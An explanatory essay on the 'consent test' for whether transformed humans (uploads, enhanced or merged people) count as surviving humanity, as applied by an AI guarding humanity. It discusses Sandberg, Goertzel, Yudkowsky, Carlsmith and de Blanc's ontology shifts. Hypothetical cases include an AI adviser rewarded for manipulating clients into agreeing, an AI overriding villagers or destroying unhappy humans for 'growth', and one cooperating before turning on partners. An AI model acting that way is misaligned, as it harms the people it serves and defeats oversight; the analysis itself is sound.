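# Consent and self-direction as a test of whether transformed humans survived

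## What question is the consent test meant to answer?

The consent test is a proposed rule for deciding whether people whom technology has profoundly changed should count as survivors. Under the rule, a change is acceptable if the people who went through it freely chose it, whatever they turned into. The rule matters to AI safety because developers may give very capable AI systems a standing instruction to keep humanity alive, and following that instruction requires some way to decide who has survived.

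Suppose an AI with that instruction has been running for two hundred years and can find nobody with an ordinary human body. Some people have replaced parts of their brains with electronics, most now run on computers, and a few million think jointly with machines. All of them report that they are doing well. If these beings are humanity, the AI has done its job, but if they are something that replaced humanity, it stood by during an extinction. The AI had to decide which view to take much earlier, when the first people volunteered for these changes, because on the first view it should leave them alone and on the second it might have to stop them.

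Instructions of roughly this kind already exist. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, forbids Claude to assist any attempt to "kill or disempower the vast majority of humanity or the human species". The prohibition does not define who belongs to humanity, and for present purposes it hardly needs to. Elsewhere, the same guidance lists consent among several factors, including reversibility, that Claude should weigh when it judges ordinary harms, but the absolute prohibitions are not subject to that weighing. On this wording, whether the ban on killing applied to uploading most of the world's population would depend on whether Claude classified uploading as killing. If it did, the population's agreement would not excuse Claude's help.

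### Enhancement, uploading and merger

Enhancement means raising a person's capacities beyond the ordinary human range. A drug that lets someone recall every page they have ever read is an enhancement, while one that restores a failing memory is medicine.

Uploading means running a computer model of a person's brain that is meant to carry on that person's mind. *Uploading* (2014), a chapter by the philosopher David Chalmers, distinguishes three forms. In destructive uploading, technicians take the brain apart to scan it, then start the model. In gradual uploading, artificial parts replace the brain's cells a few at a time. Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain intact, so the person and the model both exist and may disagree about which of them is the real one.

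Merger joins a person's mind with an AI or with other minds so closely that they think partly as one system. The categories have no sharp boundaries. A person who replaces their brain cells over twenty years might begin with an enhancement and end as an upload, with no particular day when one became the other.

### Judging the result or judging the route

A transformation can be judged by what the resulting beings are like (an end-state test) or by how it came about (a process test). The consent test is a process test, because it depends on whether the people who were changed chose to be.

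Ten thousand adults on a hypothetical island debate uploading for a decade, and then each privately decides to do it. By an end-state test that requires a human being to be a living organism with human DNA, no humans are left on the island and something terrible has happened, but nothing has gone wrong by a process test based only on whether each islander chose freely.

Suppose somebody on a neighbouring island put a drug in the water supply that left all ten thousand people healthy, cheerful and unable to object to anything. They would all still pass the biological test as living humans, but under the process test each of them would count as a violation.

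An end-state test can be psychological rather than biological. It could check whether the resulting beings have memories and feelings and care about one another, and the uploaded islanders might pass. The first island would then pass both this test and the process test, but for different reasons. If soldiers had marched the islanders to the scanners, they would still pass the psychological test, since the resulting minds could be just the same.

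### Survival, permission and catastrophe

Discussions of these cases often conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is about survival, or whether the same person still exists after the change. A question on the 2020 survey of professional philosophers, as worded in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, was whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation is "survival or death". The wording doesn't mention whether the person agreed. The second question is about permission, or whether it was acceptable to carry out the change. The third is about catastrophe, or whether an AI with orders to protect humanity should count the result as what it had to prevent.

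Suppose that destructive uploading kills the person, and that the resulting model is a new person with the dead person's memories. A well-informed adult might still be entitled to accept it, as an adult may be entitled to refuse a life-saving operation, and the change would then be permissible even though it killed her. Suppose instead that uploading preserves the person, and that a kidnapper uploads a man against his will. The man survives, although the kidnapper has wronged him badly. An AI guarding the species would have no reason to count either event as the kind of catastrophe its instructions describe, since each involves only one person.

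This changes when enough people are involved. If uploading kills, and eight billion people each permissibly accept it, then humanity is gone even though perhaps nobody has wronged anybody. A catastrophe is also possible without deaths, if everyone lives on in full health but has no say over anything that happens to them. This is presumably why Anthropic's prohibition covers disempowering people as well as killing them.

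The consent test most directly addresses whether a transformation is permissible. The people who propose it for AI also want it to settle whether the transformation is a catastrophe, and that step needs a defence. A defender can argue that extinction is terrible because it befalls people who wanted to go on living, so an end that everyone knowingly chose would be a different sort of event. An opponent will reply that eight billion voluntary deaths would clearly be a catastrophe, and that consent only establishes who should not be blamed for it. The argument is hard to settle while the question of survival remains open, because the two sides may agree about the value of choice but disagree about whether anybody died.

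### Consent and self-direction

Consent is a person's permission for a particular change, given at a particular time. Self-direction is a person's power to steer, slow or stop how they change, before, during and after the change.

Consent and self-direction can differ after a person signs a contract. Suppose a woman agrees in March to a memory implant, under a contract that also covers later updates. In June the manufacturer sends an update that makes her more patient, and in September another that dulls her interest in politics. In a thin sense, she consented to all of this by signing once in March. Whether she had self-direction depends on other facts, such as whether she could have refused the June update, reversed it in July, or taken her implant to another firm.

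A man might adjust his own implant slightly every week for thirty years, undoing any change he dislikes. He directs the whole process but never agrees to become the person he is at the end. He would pass a test that requires self-direction but fail one that strictly requires consent to the overall change.

Consent and self-direction also differ in how an AI could check them. Consent leaves a record, though the record may be misleading. Self-direction is a power, and people can hold a power for years without using it, so an unused off-switch looks much the same whether its owner was content or could never have reached it. People can also choose a change that ends their ability to choose further changes. A test of consent alone would accept this change, but anyone applying a test of self-direction has to decide whether giving up the power was a use of it or a loss of it.

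### Four people and one offer

Suppose a firm offers to upload four people. Its technicians will preserve each brain, slice it, scan the slices and run the resulting model on the firm's computers. The procedure irreversibly destroys the brain. Assume it works as well as such a procedure could, so that the uploads talk, remember and joke just as the four people did.

Ana has thought about uploading for years. She has read the critics, argued with her family and twice put the decision off, and now she says yes.

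Bruno had no interest until he began talking to an AI adviser whose developers had trained it with a reward for every client who agreed. He now says yes too, and he can give sensible reasons, most of which he first heard from the adviser.

Chen would rather stay as he is, but employers in his trade have started to hire only uploads, who work faster and do not sleep. He will lose his livelihood if he refuses to be uploaded, so he agrees.

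Mina is four. She can say "yes", but she cannot understand what she would be agreeing to, so someone else will have to answer for her.

Any end-state test gives the same verdict on all four, because the results are alike. A process test can distinguish them, and most people would probably want it to. To do so, it needs an account of which agreements count, and philosophers have several competing accounts of free choice. Ana's agreement is the easiest to accept, but her careful thought does not affect what the scanner does, so if the procedure kills Chen, it kills her too.

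### What exists in 2026

Nobody can make the four this offer today. Surgeons have implanted devices that read signals from the brain, but only in small numbers of people, and nearly always to restore an ability lost to injury or disease.

China approved such an implant for sale in March 2026, making it the first invasive brain-computer interface (BCI) to reach the market, according to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026). Electrodes above the brain's outer membrane pick up signals, software decodes them, and an air-driven glove closes the patient's hand. Patients qualify only if they cannot grasp because of a spinal cord injury in the neck but still have some upper-arm function. Liu Qiyu reports in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) that the first commercial implant went to a man in Shanghai on 13 July, ten years after a car accident impaired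 his hands. By mid-November, about 120 people in China had lived with some brain implant for more than a month, according to a scientist at Shanghai's Lingang Laboratory cited by the trade site 科技区角 in *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). Most of them were in trials, as doctors had written only 12 commercial prescriptions for the approved device.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 trial participants in January 2026, and no regulator had approved any of its devices, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a French dossier compiled from the company's own statements. The dossier's closest example of enhancement is a participant who conveyed more than 10 bits of information a second on one task, by the company's measurement. That is slightly above the 8 to 10 bits that an able-bodied person averages with a mouse.

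The merger of humans and machines remains a hope. In *The Merge*, Vance describes both Musk's expectation that the two will become one and the experience of the implant's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who can move a cursor by thinking. The implant turns his intended hand movements into commands, but it does not make him and the computer think as one system.

Uploading is further off, although in March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes how the company turned a map of the fly's brain wiring into a running model and connected it to a simulated body. The on-screen fly walks, grooms itself and feeds. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an explainer in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains which parts of the underlying brain model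 were measured and which were assumed. Researchers measured which of the fly's 139,255 neurons connect and how many contacts each pair has. They then gave every neuron the same firing threshold and electrical properties, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When they tested the model's predictions on living flies, some held and some failed. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault states that nobody has uploaded a fly, and points out that the wiring map lacks the exact strength and delay of each connection.

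The dispute depends partly on the distinction between emulation and simulation, which also matters for Ana. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original because the same internal causes are at work in it. A "simulation" only has to match the outputs. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A good simulation of Ana might satisfy her friends for some time.

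Hardly any of the data needed to emulate a human brain exists. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, and Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Such mapping requires a dead, chemically fixed brain, which is why the procedure the firm offers is destructive. Zanichelli and colleagues' report does not address whether an emulation would be conscious or preserve anyone's personality.

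Estimates of when human emulation might arrive vary widely. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts it at "likely a few decades away". *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a late 2024 survey of neuroscientists, whose median estimate was about 2125. Their median probability that the structure of a preserved brain could yield a working emulation at all was around 40%. The 312 respondents were fewer than one in ten of the people contacted. On the related question of whether a preserved brain would retain readable memories, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered near 10% and near 75%.

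## Who proposes judging transformation by choice, and why?

The consent test has no single inventor. Its main ideas come from transhumanism, a movement whose members want people to be free to use technology to exceed ordinary human limits. Early transhumanists asked who may decide what happens to a person's body. Writers on AI later took up similar ideas when they asked what a very powerful machine should do with the people around it.

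### A right to change and a right to refuse

The philosopher Max More defined "morphological freedom" in "Technological Self-Transformation" (the Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2*, 1993) as the ability to alter one's bodily form at will, through technologies such as surgery, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and uploading. His definition describes an ability and doesn't address whether others would be entitled to stop someone from using it. He set no limit on the result. Humanity+'s later *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* welcomes the prospect of people reshaping themselves until they are "no longer accurately described as human".

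Anders Sandberg (2013), in *Morphological Freedom*, turned this ability into a right. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training, first gave the argument as a talk in Berlin in 2001. He starts with the right to life, meaning that other people may not prevent someone from surviving. Being free to live is of little use to a person who may not try to live happily, so he adds a right to seek happiness. Both rights require people to act on their own judgement, and people disagree about what happiness is and how to reach it, so they also need freedom. That freedom is empty if somebody else controls a person's body, because whoever can threaten the body can demand obedience in everything else. People therefore have a right to their own bodies. (Sandberg derives a right to own things in much the same way, since people cannot survive without tools.)

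The last step combines freedom with the right to one's body. If a woman's happiness depends on a bodily change, whether dyeing her hair or changing her sex, her freedom to seek happiness must include the freedom to make that change. Sandberg extends this to the brain. Thinking is not separate from the body, so freedom of thought implies freedom of brain activity, and a government that bans a change to the brain also bans the states of mind the change would allow.

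Sandberg's right is negative, meaning that nobody may force a change on a person or prevent one, but nobody has to help. He writes, for example, that if he wants green skin, that is his own problem.

He thinks the freedom to change and the freedom to refuse protect each other. Laws that only forbid forced treatment will lose support as people get used to the treatments and stop fearing them. People who want the treatments for themselves have a lasting reason to defend everyone's control over their own body, including that of people who refuse.

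The derivation supports a right to refuse bodily change better than a right to choose it. Forcing an operation on someone plainly violates their right to their body, but banning an operation they want leaves their body untouched. The objection to a ban therefore has to rest on their general freedom to pursue happiness, and a critic who accepts limits on that freedom elsewhere can accept them here.

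Sandberg also limits the argument to informed, consenting adults. He excludes mentally ill people, beings who are not yet persons, and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems, arguing that every ethical system has messy borderline cases. These exclusions are reasonable for cosmetic surgery, but an AI guarding humanity would constantly encounter deliberate changes to motivation. An implant that makes its owner more patient changes her motivation, and merging with an AI almost certainly would too.

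### The limits Sandberg later accepted

In a critical article, the Center for Genetics and Society described the freedom Sandberg wanted as "absolute ownership of one's body". That reading of his talk is understandable, because he said that no social circumstances make it acceptable to overrule someone's morphological freedom. Sandberg is more cautious in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*. He writes that other moral duties limit the freedom, and that we can't work out where the limits fall without asking why people have the right.

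Sandberg takes three possible justifications for the right to change oneself from the philosopher Patrick Hopkins. The first is autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. If the right rests on autonomy, a change that undermines autonomy contradicts the reason for allowing it, and Sandberg concludes that it is impermissible. The second is that the right serves people's interests. It would then exclude changes that defeat the interests of the person making them, such as a permanent loss of intelligence, which Sandberg considers bad for nearly anyone. The third is human nature. Transhumanists often claim that remaking oneself is the core of human nature, and if so, the capacity to do it is the one thing that nobody may remove.

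Sandberg judges safety by whether the person handles the risk responsibly, because outsiders can hardly weigh the risks of a strange new sense or a work of body art against its value to the person who wants it. Someone who takes no precautions may not be competent to decide. He suggests asking whether they would still go ahead with a doctor in charge and complete pain relief, since someone who wanted the pain rather than the enhancement would lose interest.

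He also expects people to set limits for themselves. He cites a survey of students by Riis, Simmons and Goodwin in which between 35% and 54% were willing to enhance traits such as reflexes, rote memory or mathematical ability, but only 13% would enhance their empathy and 9% their kindness. Students' answers about hypothetical drugs are weak evidence for what people would do after decades of safe enhancement, and Sandberg allows that attitudes might shift as people meet others who have changed radically.

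The limit based on autonomy makes the consent test partly an end-state test. Suppose the islanders whose neighbour drugged their water had instead each chosen the drug, knowing that it would leave them unable to object to anything. A pure process test would accept the outcome, but an AI that applied Sandberg's limit would reject it, and to do so it would have to examine what the islanders had become.

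### Choice as one goal among three

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked what goal to give a machine that might become vastly more intelligent than people. "Transcension" is his word for a technological change deep enough to alter the nature of life and mind.

Goertzel first considers an AI that maximises only happiness. It might fill the universe with a single wave of pleasure and leave no life or intelligence in it. He therefore adds growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe, and calls the combined goal Joyous Growth. He recognises that people would probably not last long under it, because humans are far from maximally happy and an AI with this goal could painlessly destroy the unhappy or unproductive ones and replace them with better minds.

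Goertzel's remedy is to have the AI maximise choice as well, a goal he calls Voluntary Joyous Growth. He wants sentient beings to be free to choose their own destiny, even if they choose unhappiness or stagnation. The goal still assigns humanity no value in itself, since he sees no intrinsic value in preserving the past. Under this goal, people survive because they want to and because the AI gives some weight to what they want.

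Goertzel writes that free choice for all beings is "not an absolute commandment", because the AI has to balance it against happiness and growth. He does not say how much weight each should get, and the AI's decision can depend on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI could use the matter in a village to run new minds, adding 50 units of happiness and 40 of growth, but that overriding the villagers' refusal would remove 60 units of choice. If all three quantities count equally, taking the village yields a net gain of 30 units, so the AI does it. If choice counts double, the result is a net loss of 30 units, and the AI leaves the village alone.

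Goertzel's rule for conflicting wills is that the AI should back whichever choice would add more happiness and growth to the universe as a whole. If a superintelligent AI wants the village for some joyful and intricate project, this rule favours the AI. Elsewhere in the essay, Goertzel writes that the choices of individual humans about whether to remain human would be "respected and figured into the equation". His rule for conflicts guarantees only that these choices are figured in, not that they are respected.

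Goertzel considered a stricter version in which choice comes first and the other two goals matter only when wills conflict. He rejected it because all minds might retreat into private simulated worlds and play video games. Their wills would then never conflict, and they could stay unhappy and stagnant forever. A firm believer in consent might accept that outcome. At the opposite extreme, Goertzel describes Human Preservationism, which forbids people to leave human existence behind even if they all want to. He finds the position consistent but knows of no serious transhumanist who holds it.

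### Only the people who ask

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that a misaligned system will kill everyone, set a firmer condition in a post on X. He was addressing Beff Jezos, a prominent supporter of effective accelerationism, a movement whose supporters favour faster technological growth and seem relaxed about human extinction. *Unpicking Extinction*, a forum essay on the dispute, quotes the post.

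In it Yudkowsky drafted the kind of reply he would accept as substantive. His opponent would predict, as a fact about the universe, that AIs of almost any design will care about other minds as ends in themselves and will experience the universe with wonder. The opponent would also predict that humanity's descendants will forbid slavery and will raise to equality with themselves "all those and only those humans who request to be uplifted", and would promise to back off if someone convinced him that none of this was true.

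Yudkowsky was setting out a forecast for an opponent to defend, not a theory of who counts as a survivor, but the wording is precise. "All those" entitles anyone who asks to enough help to become an equal, whereas Sandberg's negative right obliges nobody to help. "Only those" forbids improving people who have not asked, however much they might gain, while an AI with Goertzel's goal could well decide that the gain justified it.

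Besides requests, Yudkowsky describes wanting the AIs to care about others and have conscious experiences. These conditions concern what the beings of the future are like rather than how they became that way. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, his view does not depend on preserving biological humans. He thus applies a process test to the people alive now and an end-state test to the civilisation around them. His wording does not settle whether a request from four-year-old Mina would count.

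### What is nobody else's business

In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from ordinary liberal politics. Clippy, a stock figure in writing about AI risk, is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, including people. Carlsmith thinks Clippy is flawed partly because of its taste for paperclips and partly because it gives no weight to what anyone else wants.

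To separate the two faults, he imagines a sect of humans who love paperclips. They are kind and law-abiding, and they spend their own money filling their garages with boxes of paperclips. He argues that, by liberal standards, they are no more of a problem than stamp collectors.

Carlsmith explains this through boundaries. He pictures the world as divided into regions, such as a person's body, home or property, each controlled by particular people. Liberal norms mostly govern what happens between regions, such as whether a trade was consensual or someone stole something. He uses the term "meddling preference" for a preference about what another person does inside their own region.

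Carlsmith's idea extends easily to uploading, though he is not writing about it. If a woman's brain is hers in the way that her house is, then a neighbour's wish that she stay biological is a meddling preference, and an AI that enforced it would be trespassing. End-state tests conflict with this outlook because anyone who ranks whole worlds by their goodness has preferences about what happens in every region. Carlsmith points to an earlier version of this conflict in the political philosopher Robert Nozick's criticism of "end-state" principles of justice.

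Carlsmith accepts that boundaries have exceptions. Parents may not torture a child in their own living room, and he would say the same of someone who tortured a conscious digital mind on a home computer. A commenter called tailcalled objected in reply that it is hard to choose which boundaries count. Parents also override a child's wishes when they decide what the child eats or have the child vaccinated, and people distinguish this from abuse mainly by the harm done. An AI that enforced boundaries would therefore need a view about harm, and people disagree bitterly about that.

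### Authority over one's own life

One argument for the consent test comes from Sandberg's derivation. Ana's body and brain are hers, so the decision to upload them is hers too. If that is right, anyone who wants to interfere must justify it. An AI that stopped her from uploading would need a better reason than its own opinion of what a human is, and an AI that forced her to upload would be at least as much in the wrong.

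The argument covers only Ana's own life. It does not follow that eight billion people, each with authority over one life, jointly have authority to end the species. Some of them are children, and each adult who uploads changes the world in which the others must decide, as Chen found when employers in his trade began to prefer uploads.

Some critics, including Dale Carrico, doubt that authority of this kind is enough even for one person. Carrico, whose objections Sandberg discusses, argues that real consent requires trustworthy information and social guarantees such as healthcare and a basic income. Sandberg regards this largely as a familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats about who should get which resources. But the dispute would affect the verdicts of an AI applying the test. Chen's agreement satisfies a purely negative right because nobody forced him, but it would probably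 fail Carrico's conditions because he agreed to keep his livelihood.

### Not knowing which futures are good

People who doubt that natural rights exist can still favour the test because they do not know which end states are good. Sandberg argues that centralised power makes mistakes more harmful, because a government's bad decision about bodies hurts everyone under it, while a person's bad decision about her own body mostly hurts herself. He imagines officials who find a cure for an expensive disability and are tempted to impose it. They would save money and believe they were doing good, but they would be attacking the identity of people who had built their lives around the disability. An AI that enforced a single idea of what a proper human is would resemble those officials but have power over far more people.

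Sandberg also argues that daring people who modify themselves can teach more cautious ones what works, and he borrows John Stuart Mill's phrase "experiments in living" to describe this. He adds a suggestion from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that people may be unable to recognise the value of some ways of living until enhancement has improved their judgement.

This is really an argument for variety, and free choice produces variety only if people choose differently. If eight billion people freely choose the same uploading procedure and it has a hidden flaw, the flaw harms everyone, just as it would if a government had imposed the procedure. Sandberg thinks a society that values diversity runs little risk of everyone making the same choice. That is a prediction about culture, and the right to change oneself that he defends does not make it more likely to come true.

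Ignorance can also be a reason to wait. *Unpicking Extinction* credits Bostrom with the view that humanity should defer irreversible changes until it is wiser, to keep its options open. An AI persuaded by this might delay Ana's upload, overriding the choice the test was supposed to protect. Wei Dai, another commenter on Carlsmith's essay, argued similarly against sharing power with AIs that have different values, since people could always hand it over later. Carlsmith replied that a few programmers could use the same argument to justify keeping power from the rest of humanity.

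### Peace among people who disagree

People are unlikely to agree soon on whether an upload is the same person as the original. Under a consent rule they may not have to, because anyone who believes uploading is death can decline it while others who believe it is immortality go ahead. Carlsmith warns that the more differences in values people treat as grounds for coercion, the more they invite either violence or enforced sameness. He adds that tolerance has practical benefits, since free societies attract people who want to live and work in them, and secure boundaries save resources that would otherwise go to fighting.

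These benefits mostly arise between parties of roughly equal power. Carlsmith thinks there may be important stages on the way to advanced AI when humans and AIs are close enough to equal for tolerance to be worthwhile. Steven Byrnes, also replying to Carlsmith, argued that this might not last, because an AI that wants allies could copy itself instead of winning anyone over, and it might cooperate for years before turning on its partners. An AI able to stop any upload on Earth would not need a truce with the people it guards. It would respect their choices only if its developers had made it care about them.

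A peaceful future can also be very bad. In a later stage of Carlsmith's thought experiment, the paperclip lovers outwork everyone else and honestly acquire most of the future's resources, while other people keep large and secure back yards. Nobody has crossed a boundary, but he still considers the result "a catastrophic waste of potential". He also accepts that a society might respect property and pass its laws democratically while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from it. If uploads turned out not to be conscious, a peaceful and entirely voluntary migration could end this way.

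## How can the test work without a definition of human?

An AI that respects people's choices still has to know whose choices to respect. The consent test can start with the people alive on a certain date and extend their standing to whatever they choose to become, so it seems that nobody has to define "human".

### The rule, applied to Ana

Let P be the starting population, meaning the people alive when the test begins. The rule has two parts:

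- Everyone in P counts.
- A later being counts if it came from someone who counts by a change that person freely chose.

Write C(x) for "x counts", and y → x for "x came from y by a change that y freely chose". Then:

C(x) if and only if x is in P, or there is some y such that C(y) and y → x.

The rule is recursive, so the answer for a later being depends on the answer for an earlier one, and so on back to somebody in P.

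Imagine that Ana turns down the firm's offer and changes herself in stages instead. She begins as A₀, a woman alive in 2026. A hearing implant that picks up ultrasound makes her A₁, and a memory prosthesis makes her A₂. Over the next ten years technicians replace her neurons with artificial ones (A₃), and finally she moves her mind onto a computer (A₄):

A₀ → A₁ → A₂ → A₃ → A₄

To find out whether A₄ counts, an AI checks that Ana freely chose each of the four changes and that A₀ belongs to P, without looking for DNA or a heartbeat.

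Suppose that a surgeon fitted the memory prosthesis without asking, while Ana was unconscious for another operation. The chain breaks between A₁ and A₂, so A₂ does not count, and neither do A₃ and A₄, even if she freely chose the later changes. This is a terrible result, because an assault on Ana leaves an AI guarding humanity with no reason to guard her.

A defender can avoid this by dropping "only if". A person who chose her changes would then be guaranteed to keep her standing. Forced changes would be wrongs for the AI to prevent, but the rule would not settle the standing of their victims. The AI would still have to decide how to treat those victims, and if it protects them because they still think and feel much as people do, it is using an end-state test. The rule also doesn't settle the standing of children born to transformed people, since a newborn is not a changed version of anybody.

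### What a list of traits gets wrong

One alternative is to give the AI a list of human traits. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts with the shortest possible list, which defines humanity as all living members of *Homo sapiens*, and describes three futures that challenge it. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, everyone's life is wretched. The species still exists in all three, yet she expects many people to feel that humanity has ended.

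A definition based on abilities and achievements, such as reasoning, art and science, handles the virus better. But Finneron-Burns points out that humanity, defined that way, could continue without any humans. She argues that people tend to build what they value about humans into their definition of humanity. If she is right, a list of traits would give the AI its programmers' opinion about what makes people worth keeping.

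An AI applying the recursive rule has grounds to stop the virus because nobody chose to lose their reason. It doesn't need to decide whether the victims would still be human. The rule is less helpful with the two survivors. Both count, but the rule doesn't set a minimum number of people for humanity to have survived.

The recursive rule also handles gradual changes better than a list of human traits does. Suppose technicians replace 1% of Ana's neurons each month, and the AI's list requires a brain that is at least half biological. By that list, she stops being human in month 51. The AI would then have a reason to halt the procedure, although month 51 changes her no more than month 50 did. Any other threshold would have the same problem. The recursive rule avoids it because the AI checks whether Ana chose the replacement and could ignore how far it had gone.

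The rule also does not exclude forms nobody has foreseen. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger asked whether humanity would be extinct if only digital emulations of people remained, and deliberately left the question open. They suspected the answer would make little difference to most safety research at the time, but allowed that it could matter later.

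Risk analysts can often avoid defining "human" by assuming that the extinction of the biological species would also end humanity's future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes these two outcomes, since descendants or other successors might carry civilisation on, but it makes this assumption for the hazardous scenarios it covers. The assumption is reasonable for a war or an engineered plague. It would be a poor guide to the island where ten thousand adults chose to upload, because the dispute there is about the possible successors.

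### What someone still has to define

The rule cannot determine its own starting population, P. It would work equally well if P were the shareholders of one company or all dolphins. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter asks what "we" means when people discuss what should survive. He suggests it might mean all humans, or only the dominant species or government at the time.

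The test therefore still needs a definition of "human", but a much easier one to write. It only has to classify creatures that exist on the starting date, and the other species in the genus *Homo* died out long ago. Hardly any living adult is a borderline case. Embryos are harder to classify, as are people whose brains have permanently stopped working while machines keep their bodies going.

The test's start date also matters. If somebody drugs an island's water supply the day before the test begins, the islanders enter P already drugged, and the rule treats that condition as the normal starting point. A late start would therefore exempt whatever people had already done to one another.

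The rule also needs a definition of "came from." If Ana arranges her own cremation, her ashes came from her by a change she freely chose, but nobody thinks the AI should protect them as part of humanity. The rule avoids this by covering only later *beings*, though deciding what counts as a being is itself a small end-state test. If Ana commissioned a chatbot trained on her diaries, it would also come from her in one sense, and it could hold a conversation, so limiting the rule to beings might not exclude it.

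One way to exclude the chatbot is to require that each stage share enough of its mental life with the stage before. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015) describes this looser idea of identity as an overlapping series of states. At thirty, a man still has something in common with his ten-year-old self, though less than he did at twenty. The overlap can eventually run out, so an old man may remember nothing of his childhood even though his middle-aged self overlapped with both the child and the old man.

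Overlap between neighbouring stages suits a recursive rule, which only ever compares neighbours. But someone has to say how much overlap is enough, and a sudden change could fall just short. The threshold that the rule removed from the definition of "human" has then moved into the definition of "came from". (Whether A₄ is the same person as A₀ is a further question, and the rule does not depend on the answer.)

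If Ana has a million copies made of her upload, they all came from her by her own choice, so they all count. An AI ordered to protect most of humanity might then satisfy that order by protecting Ana and her copies.

### When an AI's concepts change

The AI must also be able to recognise a choice, even as its understanding of the world improves. Researchers call an AI's basic concepts its ontology. An ontology shift happens when the AI replaces those concepts with better ones. A goal written in the old terms may no longer refer to what its designers meant.

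Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. Later the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and have no sharp boundaries. Its new model may not include atoms at all. Before the agent can plan, it has to work out what its goal means in the new model.

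As a remedy, de Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. The agent estimates which old state each new state corresponds to and gives the new state that old state's value. If several old states are possible, it averages their values, weighted by probability. It looks for the translation that makes the two models' predictions most similar.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the goal survived. The new middle position had no single match, corresponding to the old second position with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, standing in the new middle one would have been worth about half as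 much to it as reaching that goal.

The corridor agent's goal happened to lie at an end, but an upload may be more like the middle position, and an AI could not safely act on the answer "half a person". De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it needs too much computation for large models.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, applies the problem to people. Someone who learns that minds consist of parts has to decide how to value creatures that have only some of them, such as chimpanzees. If programmers redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, their definition will determine whether a chimpanzee is a person, even if they never considered chimpanzees. The AI could ask the programmers what they meant, but it would need to identify them first, and its concept of "programmer" can fail too. In Arbital's example,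 an AI that defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms can't find any programmers when it searches a universe of quantum fields.

### Whether "choice" outlasts "human"

A defender of the consent test could claim that "choice" will survive such shifts better than "human" does. "Human" names a biological species, so it fits A₄ badly once her cells are gone. A being makes a choice when she considers an offer, could turn it down, and her refusal would affect what happens, and none of this requires cells.

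Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* supports the defender up to a point. It proposes that when something people value turns out to consist of smaller things, they should by default keep valuing it under the new description. For example, people had no reason to stop enjoying a warm room when they learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. By the same reasoning, an AI that respects choices can keep respecting them if they turn out to be patterns of activity in a brain or a program.

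Heat is an easy example, however, because the motion of particles corresponds closely to what people already meant by the word. The Arbital entry also describes people who value "warmth" and apply the word to both fireplaces and chili peppers. They would discover that they had valued two different things, and would have to decide which to keep valuing. According to the entry, free will seems impossible to define coherently, but it still recommends finding the best available match rather than giving up on the idea.

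"Choice" could easily split in this way, because it normally combines things that software can separate. When Ana the biological woman says yes, her answer normally reflects what she wants, and it comes from one mind that will live with the result. But a technician could edit an upload until it agreed, or run a thousand copies and keep only the one that said yes. If Ana merged with nine other people, the group might agree to something that none of the ten would have accepted alone. An AI with a complete model of her brain would find causes behind every answer, whether she had thought for ten years or a technician had adjusted her that morning, so it would already have to know which causes invalidate a choice.

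In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview with an AI safety researcher, Armstrong contrasts easy extensions of a concept with hard ones. A car in a slightly unfamiliar colour is still a car, but after an extreme ontology change it may be unclear what to do. A hearing implant is an easy case for both "human" and "choice", while gradual neuron replacement is a much harder case for "human". Once people can edit, copy and join minds, "choice" is not obviously easier to extend than "human".

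The test may also fail less visibly than a definition of "human" would. An AI that has lost the meaning of "choice" may still find billions of beings who say yes, so it and its overseers might not notice a problem. If it could no longer apply "human", it would find no humans anywhere, which should alarm it or them.

### Small steps that add up

Even with every term defined, the rule compares each stage only with the one before it. Suppose each change Ana makes preserves 95% of the values she held just before it, and she is happy with the loss. After 20 changes, she retains only about 36% of her original values (0.95²⁰).

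| Number of changes | 95% kept each time | 99% kept each time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A₀ might have refused if someone had offered her all 20 changes at once, but the rule only requires each version to accept the next. She accepts A₁, A₁ accepts A₂, and so on, and the final version inherits her standing whether or not she would have wanted it to.

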